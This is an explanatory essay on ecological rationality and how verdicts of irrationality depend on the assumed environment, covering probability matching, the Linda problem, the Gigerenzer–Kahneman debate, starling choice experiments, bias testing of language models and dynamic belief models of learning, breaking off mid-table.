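# When a Verdict of Irrationality Rests on the Wrong Environment: Ecological Rationality and the Testing of AI Agents

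## How behaviour comes to be scored as irrational

In psychology, economics and now the testing of AI systems, researchers call behaviour irrational when it departs from a *normative model*, which combines a rule for what an agent ought to choose or believe with a description of the environment that the rule assumes. Most of the rules come from logic, probability theory and expected utility theory, under which an agent should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. The experimenter supplies the description of the environment but may never write it down. A departure that is consistently in the same direction is a *bias*.

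The best-known catalogue of biases comes from *heuristics-and-biases research*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. In *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people replace hard calculations with a few simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, which are "quite useful" in general but sometimes produce "severe and systematic errors". Their first example is that people judge an object's distance partly by how sharp it looks. This works within a single scene, because farther objects look less sharp, but it makes objects seem too far away in haze and too near in very clear air.

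*Ecological rationality* is the fit between a decision rule and the structure of the environment in which an agent uses it. It is also the name of a research programme whose members ask where a rule works before asking whether it obeys the laws of probability. Gerd Gigerenzer, its most prominent advocate, argued with Kahneman over how many of the catalogued biases are really biases.

### One light, two ways of guessing

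In a simple computer game, a light comes on green in 70% of trials and red in 30%, with each trial independent of the ones before it. The player guesses the colour before each trial and earns a small payment for each correct guess. Psychologists have run versions of this game since the 1950s. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) recounts that people in the early experiments tended to guess green on about 70% of trials and red on the rest. Choosing each option in proportion to how often it pays is called *probability matching*. The alternative, *maximizing*, is to always choose the option most likely to pay.

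A player who maximizes guesses green every time and is right 70% of the time. A player who matches is right on 70% of the green guesses and on 30% of the red ones, which gives

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

Over a hundred trials, matching earns about twelve fewer payments than always guessing green. Any other mixture of guesses also earns less on average. If a player guesses green on a share *q* of trials, without knowing which ones will turn out green, the expected accuracy is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. Every red guess swaps a 70% chance of a payment for a 30% chance of the same payment. Koehler and James point out that this violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer the gamble with the better chance of an identical prize.

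So the matcher gets a verdict of irrationality. That verdict has four parts:

1. the observed behaviour (green on 70% of the guesses);
2. the goal that the evaluator ascribes to the player (to earn as much as possible);
3. the environment that the evaluator assumes (independent draws, 70% green);
4. the choice that best serves that goal in that environment (green, every time).

The evaluator sees only the behaviour, and calculates the best choice from a goal and an environment. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Herbert Simon made the general point that once the goals are given, the characteristics of the environment entirely determine the rational behaviour. Simon used the same game, with X's and O's in place of lights, and arrived at the same 58%. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the wrong answer when applied to the wrong goal or the wrong environment.

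The same behaviour can suit one goal and fail another. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked language models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request a hundred times. When the request was for "1" on 49% of occasions, the models answered "0" almost every time. All eight models tested, which were current in 2025, behaved in roughly this way. In the light game this would be maximizing and would earn the best possible score, but it was a failure here because Yang and Zhang had asked for a proportion. They also posed a gene-sequencing problem in which a fragment of genetic material fits two genes equally well, and the final tally should mirror the true activity of both. With 1,000 earlier fragments assigned to gene A and 1,500 to gene B, the right policy is probability matching, which means choosing A 40% of the time. The five models that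 tried this problem worked out the policy in their reasoning but still picked the likelier gene nearly every time.

### What has to be true for 70% to be the best score

At the start of the light game, a player cannot know whether the sequence has a pattern, whether the chances will shift, or whether the light responds to the guesses. The calculation above assumes an answer to each of these questions. It rests on four main assumptions, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

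*Stationarity* is the assumption that the probabilities governing outcomes do not change over time. Some changes do not affect which strategy is best. If the chance of green falls from 90% to 50% halfway through the session, green remains at least as good a guess as red throughout. But if it falls from 100% to 40%, always guessing green scores 70% on average, while switching to red at the midpoint scores 80%. A player who suspects changes of this sort has a reason to give recent outcomes more weight than older ones, which is called *recency*.

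The draws are independent, whereas many natural conditions show *autocorrelation*, meaning that conditions at one time or place tend to resemble those nearby. Suppose a green light is followed by another green 90% of the time, and a red by another red about 77% of the time. Over a long session, 70% of the lights are still green. A player who always guesses the last colour shown is right whenever the colour does not change, which is on 86% of trials. Because these guesses copy the light one step late, 70% of them are green, so an evaluator who only counted guesses would record probability matching.

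In the guessing task, nobody else's guess affects a player's reward. This changes when there are *competitors*, other agents whose choices alter what a given choice pays. Suppose green is correct on 70% of trials and red on the other 30%. Each trial carries one dollar, split among everyone who guessed right, and nine players all guess green. A tenth player who also guesses green earns an average of seven cents per trial, while one who guesses red earns thirty. Red is then the *best response*, the choice that earns most given what the other players do. When every player's strategy is a best response to all the others, the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

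Each correct guess pays the same amount. If a correct red guess paid three times as much as a correct green one, guessing red would be worth 0.9 on average and guessing green 0.7, so the maximizing player would earn less by always guessing green.

The game is also simplified in that the player sees the colour whatever the guess was, so guessing red gives no extra information. In a *bandit task*, by contrast, an agent chooses repeatedly among options and must learn their payoffs by trying them, so an option that currently looks worse may be worth trying for what it reveals. If the payoffs drift, the bandit is called "restless", and what the agent learned earlier goes out of date.

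Experimenters can make all the assumptions of the light game true. Koehler and James describe a version with ten pairs of cups, one green and one red in each pair. Before the participant came in, an experimenter hid a dollar coin under one cup of every pair, choosing the colour by rolling a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones. The participants knew this. They made all ten guesses before anyone turned over a cup, and they kept the coins they found. Because the coins were already hidden, their locations could not change or depend on the guesses, and no one else was competing for them. Matching was still one of the two most common responses. Whatever their reasons, the people who matched gave up money they could have expected to win.

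### The choice and the rule behind it

An agent usually follows a *decision rule*, a mapping from what it has observed to what it does, rather than working out each choice from scratch. Examples are "always guess green" and "guess the last colour". A rule has to be judged over many choices, because even a good rule will sometimes produce a bad choice. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, distinguish the optimality of a program (their term for what drives an agent's behaviour) from the optimality of a particular choice. They also distinguish the environment in which a researcher observes the agent from the environments to which the agent has adapted. For AI systems, we need to distinguish a third kind of environment.

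- The *test environment* is the situation that the agent actually faces during the test.
- The *formative environment* is the set of conditions that shaped its way of deciding, through evolution, learning or training.
- The *target environment* is the set of conditions in which somebody wants the agent to act after the test.

For a wild animal the formative and target environments may be much the same place. For a piece of software all three can differ.

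The light game shows how much can depend on which environment the evaluator has in mind. These are the long-run scores of the two rules:

| Decision rule | Independent light | Streaky light |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess green | 70% | 70% |
| Guess the last colour | 58% | 86% |

Green comes up equally often under both lights, and the two rules stay the same. Their ranking reverses only because the outcomes come in a different order.

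### Two ways for a verdict to go wrong

Suppose that the light in the laboratory is streaky but the evaluator scores the game as though the draws were independent. The player who guesses the last colour looks like a matcher, and the evaluator reports an error that loses twelve points. But the player made no error, because guessing the last colour scored 86% and the supposedly rational choice would have scored 70%. We can call this a *misdescribed test*, in which the normative model is wrong about the agent's situation and the verdict on the choice is therefore false.

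Evaluators probably rarely misdescribe the environment in the simplest laboratory tasks, because the experimenter set it up. The risk becomes significant when other players take part, or when the evaluator judges behaviour outside the laboratory, such as in a market or a forest. The description of the environment is then a factual claim about things the evaluator did not arrange, so it needs evidence like any other factual claim.

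Now suppose that the light really is independent and the player makes the same guesses. The player scores 58%, and the evaluator is right to call the guesses a mistake. But it does not follow that the player decides badly in general, because the same rule beats maximizing by sixteen points under a streaky light. In an *overextended verdict*, the normative model describes the test correctly and the choice is a mistake there, but the evaluator wrongly infers from that choice that the rule behind it is bad in general.

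Biologists have pressed this second complaint hardest. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues argue that laboratory studies of animals tend to strip out the variation and autocorrelation found in most natural habitats. Honeybees that have come to expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a source that drops to 20% than bees that have only ever had 20%. That looks irrational if only the present offer matters. The standard procedure for showing such effects removes any link between past and future conditions, so a rule that exploits such a link will produce poor choices there.

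The evaluator has to rescore a misdescribed test, but can correct an overextended verdict by keeping the score and claiming less about what it means.

Finding an environment where a rule does well is not enough to excuse its errors, because almost any rule does well somewhere. "Always guess red", for example, is unbeatable where red is common. Defending a rule requires showing that the formative or the target environment has the structure that favours it. Fawcett and colleagues concede that one plausible adaptive explanation does not rule out others, and they want such models to predict which species will show a bias most strongly. Lewis and colleagues are stricter, and would have theorists appeal to another environment only when the agent's behaviour does not match what is optimal in the test environment. If the target environment resembles the test, a rule that fails the test is a bad rule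 for that target, even if it worked well in the formative environment.

### Language models as the agents under test

A language model is a program trained to predict text, and a *language model agent* is one that takes a series of actions and receives their results. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes this as a loop of observing, reasoning and acting, in which the model calls tools such as a web search or a program that runs code. In the notation of *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the agent's decision rule is a policy π(*a* | *h*), the probability of taking action *a* given the history *h* of everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward. A fixed policy can still learn, because the history is an input. "Guess the last colour" is a policy that uses only the final entry in the history.

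*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits an agent's policy into the base model and the scaffold, the surrounding software that manages prompts, memory and tool use. A bad score therefore can't be attributed to either part alone, at least until someone varies one and holds the other fixed.

Researchers now give language models the tests that psychologists devised for people, often on a much larger scale than in human studies. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers eight biases in 45 models, with more than 2.8 million responses. These tests are often *benchmarks*, published sets of test items with a scoring rule. The rule compares each response with an *answer key*, the response that the test counts as rational. The item may not state the goal and the environment that make this response the best choice.

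A language model's formative environment is its training, which can produce odd behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in text. A tendency to favour common numbers helps a model predict the next word but doesn't help it count. The test was described accurately and the answers were wrong, which was a real problem for anyone who wanted the model to count.

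Human biases may enter a model by a similar route. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes that models copy the biased behaviour described in their training text, even when that text is a scientific paper that labels the behaviour as a bias. If that is right, the common defence that seemingly irrational behaviour works well in its usual environment is weaker for language models than for animals. Natural selection tends to favour rules that serve an animal in the conditions it usually meets, so a strange habit in a bird is at least a hint that the habit was once useful. Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not they were choosing well.

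## The case against fixed standards of rationality, and the defence

Critics have argued for decades that many of the biases psychologists find in people are not mistakes. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made an early version of this argument in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981). He took ordinary people's intuitions as the final test of good reasoning. On that view, individuals can make mistakes, but no experiment could show that people in general reason by bad rules.

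This is hard to accept where a common mistake costs money. In the coin game described earlier, the matchers would not have won more money even if everyone had agreed that matching was sensible.

Later critics, above all Gigerenzer, mostly rely on an argument that does not need intuition to be the final judge:

1. A normative model settles what an agent ought to choose or believe only where its assumptions hold.
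2. In many experiments the assumptions fail, either in the experiment itself or in the surroundings where the participants usually decide.
3. So a departure from the model in these experiments does not show that the participants are irrational.

The second premise covers both of the evaluator's mistakes described earlier. The evaluator misdescribes the test if the assumptions fail in the experiment, and risks overextending the verdict if they fail only in the participants' usual surroundings.

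### The Linda problem

Much of the dispute concerns one question. Participants read about Linda, who is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judge which of these is more probable:

- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

About 85% of participants choose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this answer breaks the *conjunction rule*, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge by *representativeness*, which here means how closely Linda resembles the type of person each option describes.

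Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, denied that it is a mistake to rate "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". "Probable" can also mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and the description of Linda would be pointless if the question were purely mathematical. Between 20% and 50% of participants also seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. Neither option then includes the other, so the conjunction rule does not apply.

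The test is misdescribed for anyone who read the question this way. Gigerenzer's main evidence that many people did comes from a version that asks "how many", which has only a mathematical meaning. When the experimenter asks how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, errors fall to 20% or less.

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) pointed out that they themselves had discovered the effect of counting. Unlike Gigerenzer, they argued that it occurs because picturing 100 people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. In one problem, participants estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack and how many were both over 55 and had had one. When they estimated percentages, 65% gave the narrower group the larger figure. When they estimated numbers out of 100, 25% did so, and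 reversing the order of the questions cut this to 11%. The high error rate with percentages is awkward for Gigerenzer's explanation, because a percentage of a surveyed group also has a plain mathematical meaning.

Most participants also preferred to bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller. Someone who took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist" could sensibly make that bet, but Tversky and Kahneman's dice game allows no such reading. Participants picked a sequence that would win them $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. Most people chose the longer sequence, even though it cannot appear without the shorter one inside it. Gigerenzer replied that these errors also largely disappear when people judge frequencies. Asking for frequencies may help to prevent the mistake, but the people who chose the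 longer sequence still reduced their chance of winning.

Kahneman and Tversky then put the Linda question to separate groups. Out of 1,000 women who fit the description, one group estimated how many were bank tellers and the other how many were feminist bank tellers. The median estimate was in the range 13 to 20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer objected that nobody had contradicted themselves, since no participant gave both answers. This is true, but the two medians cannot both be accurate.

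### Whether the rule applies to everyone

Gigerenzer had argued more generally, in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory. *Frequentist* statisticians define probability as a long-run proportion in repeated events, so they assign no probability to whether Linda is a bank teller.

Kahneman and Tversky called this position "normative agnosticism". They answered that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, whether or not it makes sense to put a number on either. Gigerenzer replied that if the person is close to death, a sensible listener might think the question is about this week versus the rest of the year. But that listener is only comparing different events, and dying within a week is still one way of dying within a year.

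The philosopher Peter Vranas thought that the two sides were partly talking past each other. As Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, reports, Gigerenzer told him that he did not deny that there are standards for judging single events. His complaint was that Kahneman and Tversky had assumed their standards without defending them. Vranas therefore set out three existing defences:

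- People whose preferences meet some simple conditions, such as transitivity (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C), act as if they were maximizing expected utility with consistent probabilities.
- People whose confidence breaks the laws of probability can end up accepting bets that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.
- For any set of beliefs that breaks those laws, there is another set that is more accurate whatever turns out to be true.

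The betting argument applies easily to Linda. Suppose someone is 30% confident that she is a bank teller and 50% confident that she is a feminist bank teller, and will trade at those prices. They buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller, and sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if she is a bank teller, which leaves them 20 cents down. If she is a feminist bank teller, the payouts cancel. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, they lose another dollar. If she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays. They lose at least 20 cents in every case.

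Vranas concedes that the argument shows only that an opponent could exploit such a person, not that one will. Still, the argument does not depend on repeated events or on facts about Linda.

Gigerenzer answered in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* (2001) that a rule is not a standard of good reasoning by itself, and that researchers have to construct the standard for each kind of situation. Vranas replied in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms* (2001) that a rule against murder can apply everywhere, even though we have to find out whether a killing was an accident before saying that somebody broke it. Similarly, the conjunction rule can apply to everyone, even though we have to find out what a participant meant by "probable".

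Vranas mostly defends the rule in a normative model, while Gigerenzer's best examples mostly concern the model's description of the environment. The opening premise is clearly true of some models taken as a whole, such as the one behind "always guess green" in the light game. But the conjunction rule would still hold in a changing world or one full of competitors, so the critique is weakest where an answer key depends on logic alone.

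### When the model was wrong

Many answer keys do depend on facts. In Tversky and Kahneman's cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to a hit-and-run says that the cab was blue, and a court finds that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the cab was blue:

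(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41.

This assumes that the witness was as reliable on the night as in the court's test. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum pointed out that the court had used equal numbers of blue and green cabs, and that a witness's readiness to say "blue" may depend on how many blue cabs the witness expects to see. According to Gigerenzer, the right answer can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on what the witness knew and was trying to do. Tversky and Kahneman later reworded the problem so that the court tested the witness in the same circumstances as on the night. Vranas agrees that evaluators have to check such assumptions, but sees no conflict between statistical rules here, because the same rule gives different answers when the facts differ.

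The missing fact may be how somebody else behaves. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. Switching wins the prize two times in three if the host always reveals a goat and offers the switch, but it never wins if the host makes the offer only to contestants who have picked the winning door.

Researchers can also get the statistics wrong. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), Gigerenzer argues that researchers tend to see systematic biases where there is only random error, or no error at all. One example is the "hot hand" in basketball, the belief that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. Kahneman and Tversky cited this belief in 1996 as an error that persists despite plenty of experience. The original 1985 study assumed that without a hot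 hand, a player who hits half of all shots should also hit half of those that follow a streak of hits.

That turns out to be wrong in short records. Suppose a player hits (H) or misses (M) with equal chances and takes four shots. Of the sixteen possible records, six contain a shot taken straight after two hits:

| Record | Shots taken after two hits | Share that went in |
|---|---|---|
| HHHH | 2 | 100% |
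| HHHM | 2 | 50% |
| HHMH | 1 | 0% |
| HHMM | 1 | 0% |
| MHHH | 1 | 100% |
| MHHM | 1 | 0% |

Four of these eight shots went in, but the average of the six shares is only 42%, because a record with one such shot counts as much as a record with two. The shortfall is smaller over 100 shots, the number each player took in the study, but does not vanish. A player who hits 50% after a streak is therefore doing better than chance predicts. Gigerenzer reports that when Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo corrected for this, they found that a hot hand raised players' success by about 11 percentage points, so the players had been right to believe in it.

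Gigerenzer similarly defends people who think that heads-heads-tails (HHT) is more likely than three heads in a row (HHH). In four flips of a coin, HHT appears at least once in four of the sixteen possible sequences, and HHH in only three. But he accepts that this intuition is wrong for exactly three flips, where each result has a one-in-eight chance. Whether participants made a mistake therefore depends on which question the experimenter asked.

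These cases do not clear people of every bias. Kahneman and Tversky counted twelve biases in their 1974 paper and said that only two concerned the probability of single events. Gigerenzer counted thirteen, with single-event examples for five. On either count, the frequentist objection does not apply to most of the list. One of the remaining biases is *anchoring*, in which an arbitrary number shifts people's later estimates, such as their estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. That question had a true answer, and the arbitrary number was no evidence about it.

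In other experiments the model fits the test but not ordinary life. Many studies have found that people are overconfident. When they say they are 90% sure of an answer, they may be right only 75% of the time. Gigerenzer argues that the choice of questions often produces this result. Someone asked whether New York or Rome is further south may choose Rome because it is warmer. Warmth is usually a good guide to latitude, but it fails for this pair, and a quiz with many such pairs will make people look overconfident.

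Kahneman and Tversky replied that overconfidence persists with randomly chosen questions if they are hard enough. Gigerenzer later cited an analysis by Peter Juslin and colleagues of 130 studies. Overconfidence disappeared across the 35 studies that used random questions, and difficulty did not explain the result. This is better evidence than the handful of studies Kahneman and Tversky relied on. Still, people who were 90% sure and right 75% of the time were overconfident about the questions they were asked. Vranas adds that we would not want an overconfident surgeon, even if the overconfidence were limited to cases that look easier than they are.

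### Being consistent and being right

Kahneman and Tversky thought they disagreed with Gigerenzer about psychology less than his tone suggested, and Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002), in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, set out to dissolve the dispute. One remaining difference is over what makes a judgement good. An evaluator can check whether someone's judgements are consistent with each other, which often requires no knowledge of the environment. Proponents of ecological rationality instead check whether the judgements succeed, either by being accurate or by getting the person what they want.

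Consistency does not guarantee success. Someone who is 90% sure that Linda is a bank teller and 90% sure that she is a feminist bank teller obeys the conjunction rule, but is badly wrong if Linda works in a school.

Inconsistency may also do little harm in practice. Gigerenzer cites a review by Hal Arkes and colleagues that covered more than 100 studies of people with intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory, a trader could drain such people of money by charging them for each trade around the cycle, but the review found no study in which this happened. Gigerenzer acknowledges that this lack of evidence does not show that inconsistency is harmless, and few of the experiments were designed to measure effects on income or health.

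The accuracy argument that Vranas describes connects the two standards. Take the person who gave 0.3 to "bank teller" and 0.5 to "feminist bank teller". One way to measure inaccuracy is to give each true statement the value 1 and each false one the value 0, and add up the squared distances between these values and the person's confidence. The table compares this penalty with the penalty for giving 0.4 to both statements:

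| The truth about Linda | Penalty for 0.3 and 0.5 | Penalty for 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a bank teller | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| A feminist bank teller | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The consistent pair is more accurate in every case, so the inconsistent person could have done better in any environment. But the improvement is sometimes tiny, and finding it takes effort. A consistent person can also be less accurate than an inconsistent one. Giving 0.9 to both statements is consistent, but if Linda is not a bank teller, the penalty is 1.62, nearly five times as much as for the inconsistent pair. A rough rule that suits its environment can therefore be more accurate than a consistent one based on false assumptions about that environment.

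### What people accept once they understand

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West used differences between people as evidence about which standard is right. If the standard answer to a problem is correct and people miss it through haste or limited ability, people who understand the problem better should give that answer more often. If the standard answer is wrong for the problem, there is no obvious reason why better understanding would lead people to it.

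In work published around 2000, Stanovich and West found that people with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability were more likely to give the standard answer to many of the classic problems, including the Linda problem. They also showed people arguments for and against the standard answers and looked at which way they changed their minds. On some problems about base rates (how common something is to begin with), however, the more able participants were no more likely to give the standard answer. By Stanovich and West's own reasoning, that is a reason to doubt the standard answers to those problems.

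Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, argues that people recognize good reasoning more easily than they produce it, and other findings fit this idea. In Kahneman and Tversky's study of 1,000 women, 64% of the participants who estimated both groups obeyed the conjunction rule. Some of the best evidence comes from Gigerenzer's side. After a two-hour course in restating probabilities as counts, the share of students' answers that agreed with Bayes' rule rose from 10% to 90%, and was still 90% three months later. Gigerenzer counts these answers as correct, so he does not reject every fixed rule.

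Gigerenzer objected to using popular opinion as a standard, because researchers who say that people's intuitions are unreliable cannot also appeal to those intuitions to justify the rule. Stanovich and West partly avoid this objection by comparing people's first answers with the ones they accept after more thought. But people may change their answers out of deference to an expert, and those who do well on tests may simply be better at guessing what the tester wants. An explanation of the problem may also supply assumptions that were missing from it. Agreement with the standard answer then shows that the answer is right for the problem as explained, which may not be the problem participants first read.

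### Biologists who keep the optimality model

Starlings can make choices that look just as irrational, and a misunderstanding of the word "probable" cannot explain them. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings a choice between two options. With either option, any food arrived after ten seconds. The "Info" option delivered food on 20% of trials, and a coloured light showed immediately whether it was coming. The "Noninfo" option delivered food on 50% of trials, but its lights carried no information. The birds could not use the information, since they had to wait the ten seconds anyway.

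They nevertheless came to choose Info 99.9% of the time, giving up 60% of the food they could have had. They kept choosing it when its chance of giving food fell to 10%. At 5%, their average preference for it dropped to about 75%, and they switched to Noninfo only when the chance was zero. They seem to have understood the lights, since in direct choices they preferred the light that meant certain food to one that meant a 50% chance of food, and preferred a 50% chance to none.

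Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this with a model of hunting. A wild predator abandons the chase when it sees its prey escape, so it rarely has to wait for food that it knows is not coming. Let *p* be the chance of catching the prey, *t* the length of a full chase and *s* the average time needed to find prey. Leaving out eating time, a predator that has to finish every chase catches *p*/(*s* + *t*) prey per second. A predator that learns the outcome immediately, and can give up if the prey will escape, catches *p*/(*s* + *pt*). If the bird also ignores the search time *s*, Info is worth *p*/*pt*, or 1/*t*, however small *p* is, while Noninfo is worth only 0.5/*t*.

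The model predicts that the preference will disappear if the informative signal comes too late to save any time. When the experimenters delayed the signal until the end of the ten seconds, the birds chose Noninfo almost every time.

However, being able to abandon a chase does not explain the preference by itself. With the chances and delay used in the experiment, giving up early would make Info the better option only if the next prey took less than about 3.3 seconds to find. With the experiment's 25 seconds between trials, even a bird that was free to leave would get about 0.007 rewards per second from Info and 0.014 from Noninfo. The explanation therefore also requires that the birds ignore search time. Vasconcelos and colleagues derive this assumption from theories of how animals learn, and do not show that ignoring search time benefits animals in the wild.

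Vasconcelos and colleagues see the result as a reason to keep using optimality models. Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten had written that a theory of bounded rationality, which takes account of limited time and knowledge, can do without optimization. Vasconcelos and colleagues answer that this may be true of an animal's mental processes, but that natural selection has shaped those processes over many generations. When an animal does not behave as a model predicts, they revise the model's picture of the natural environment and test what the revised version predicts. Without that test, a researcher could excuse any behaviour with a story about the wild.

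Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer asked in 2007 whether we should expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour. They answered that it should produce rules that perform well where they evolved. Several rules may do well there and yet perform very differently in a laboratory, so a bad choice in the laboratory may be a side effect of a good rule. They also considered the possibility that researchers are wrong about what is optimal because they have studied too simple a situation.

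Even in the wild, natural selection may favour behaviour that does not give each individual the best average result. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* describes a population in which each individual makes one choice that determines how many offspring it has. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely and affect everyone alike. A risky choice brings three offspring in a good year and none in a bad one, for an average of 1.5. A safe choice always brings 1.1. If everyone makes the risky choice, the population dies out in the first bad year. If everyone makes the safe one, it grows by 10% per generation. If each individual has a 20% chance of making the risky choice, a large population multiplies by 1.48 in good years and 0.88 in bad ones, so its long-run growth is about 14% per generation. Yet an observer who expected individuals to maximize their average number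 of offspring would say that four out of five had chosen wrongly.

Whether any particular bias has such an origin is a separate question. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* points out that natural selection does not operate on principles of coherence, but leaves to future research whether the monkeys' biases occur in the wild and affect their fitness.

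### Which mistake each argument can establish

| Argument | What it can establish, if the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Participants understood the question differently | A misdescribed test, for those participants |
| The model left out a relevant fact or used the wrong statistics | A misdescribed test |
| The test questions were unlike the ones people usually face | An overextended verdict |
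| Inconsistency rarely costs people much | An overextended verdict |
| The decision rule works well where it evolved | An overextended verdict |

Vranas's arguments support the verdict against inconsistent judgements, provided the evaluator has understood what the person meant. Stanovich and West's evidence supports an answer key for the problem as people come to understand it. Neither shows how well the same people would do in another environment. Although information is useful in the wild, the caged starlings still went without food they could have had.

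## When the world changes and old evidence loses value

The starling model depends on one particular feature of hunting, but conditions change in most habitats. An agent in a changing world should not give all its past experience the same weight, and the way it learns can look superstitious to an evaluator who assumes that conditions stay the same.

A rule that picks whichever option won last time scores 58% in the light game, where it means guessing the last colour. Now suppose that one of two options always wins and the other never does, but that the two swap places with probability 0.1 before each trial. The last winner wins again nine times out of ten, so the rule scores 90%.

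Another player chooses whichever option has won more often so far. In the light game, this player soon settles on green and scores 70%. In the swapping world, the same method becomes less accurate over time. Each option wins about half the time in the long run, so the totals become less and less useful for telling which one is winning now. The player is right about 55% of the time after 100 trials and about 52% after 1,000, with accuracy continuing to fall towards 50%.

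Evidence becomes less informative as it ages. The chance that the winner from *n* trials ago is also the winner now is ½(1 + 0.8ⁿ), which is 90% for the last trial, 66% for five trials back, 55% for ten and 51% for twenty. A running total nevertheless gives a win from twenty trials ago as much weight as the latest one.

Many real environments probably lie between these two, with payoffs that are unreliable and also shift occasionally. Whether the last-winner rule is worth using there depends on how often conditions change and how reliably the better option pays. A good learner would usually consider more than the last trial but give older evidence less weight.

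### Fixed odds and shifting odds

Yu and Cohen's *Sequential effects* (2008) used this idea to explain a puzzle about reaction times. In an experiment by Raymond Cho and colleagues, participants saw either a small "o" or a large "O" and pressed a button to show which it was. The order was random, so earlier symbols could not help anyone predict the next one. People still responded faster and more accurately when a symbol continued a recent pattern, such as a run of repetitions or alternations, and they were slowest when a symbol broke a run. Psychologists call these differences *sequential effects*.

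Yu and Cohen compared two ideal learners. Both estimate γ, the probability that the next symbol will repeat the last one. Here *x* = 1 means a repetition and *x* = 0 means an alternation.

The *fixed belief model* describes a learner who thinks that γ is unknown but never changes. Its initial belief is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters *a* and *b* act like imaginary repetitions and alternations seen in advance. After *t* trials with *r* repetitions, Bayes' rule gives

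p(γ | x₁, …, xₜ) ∝ γʳ⁺ᵃ⁻¹ (1 − γ)ᵗ⁻ʳ⁺ᵇ⁻¹.

The predicted chance of another repetition is the mean of this distribution, (*r* + *a*)/(*t* + *a* + *b*). All trials count equally, so each new one changes the prediction less as the record grows.

The *dynamic belief model* describes a learner who thinks that γ keeps its value from one trial to the next with probability α. Otherwise the world draws a new γ from the initial distribution p₀. Before each trial, the learner therefore mixes what it currently believes with what it believed at the start:

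p(γₜ = γ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = α p(γₜ₋₁ = γ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + (1 − α) p₀(γ).

The mean of this mixture is the prediction for trial *t*. Once the learner sees the outcome, it updates by Bayes' rule as usual:

p(γₜ | x₁, …, xₜ) ∝ P(xₜ | γₜ) p(γₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here P(xₜ | γₜ) is γₜ for a repetition and 1 − γₜ for an alternation. All the forgetting happens in the mixing step. If α is 1, there is no mixing, and the learner becomes the fixed learner.

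Yu and Cohen showed that a much simpler calculation comes close to the same predictions. If *P* was the prediction for the latest trial and *x* is what happened, then

P(next) ≈ ½(1 − α) + ⅓α*x* + ⅔α*P*.

The thirds arise because a learner with a flat initial belief raises its estimate of γ from ½ to ⅔ after a single repetition. The term ½(1 − α) moves the prediction towards even odds, in case γ has just changed. Each observation's influence is multiplied by ⅔α with every further trial, so a learner who expects faster change, and therefore has a lower α, gives less weight to older observations.

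Suppose that both learners have a flat initial belief and currently think a repetition is as likely as not. The dynamic learner uses α = 0.77, and the fixed learner has already seen 50 repetitions and 50 alternations. They then see three repetitions in a row, followed by an alternation:

| Latest trial | Dynamic prediction | Fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repetition | 0.63 | 0.50 |
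| Repetition | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Repetition | 0.73 | 0.51 |
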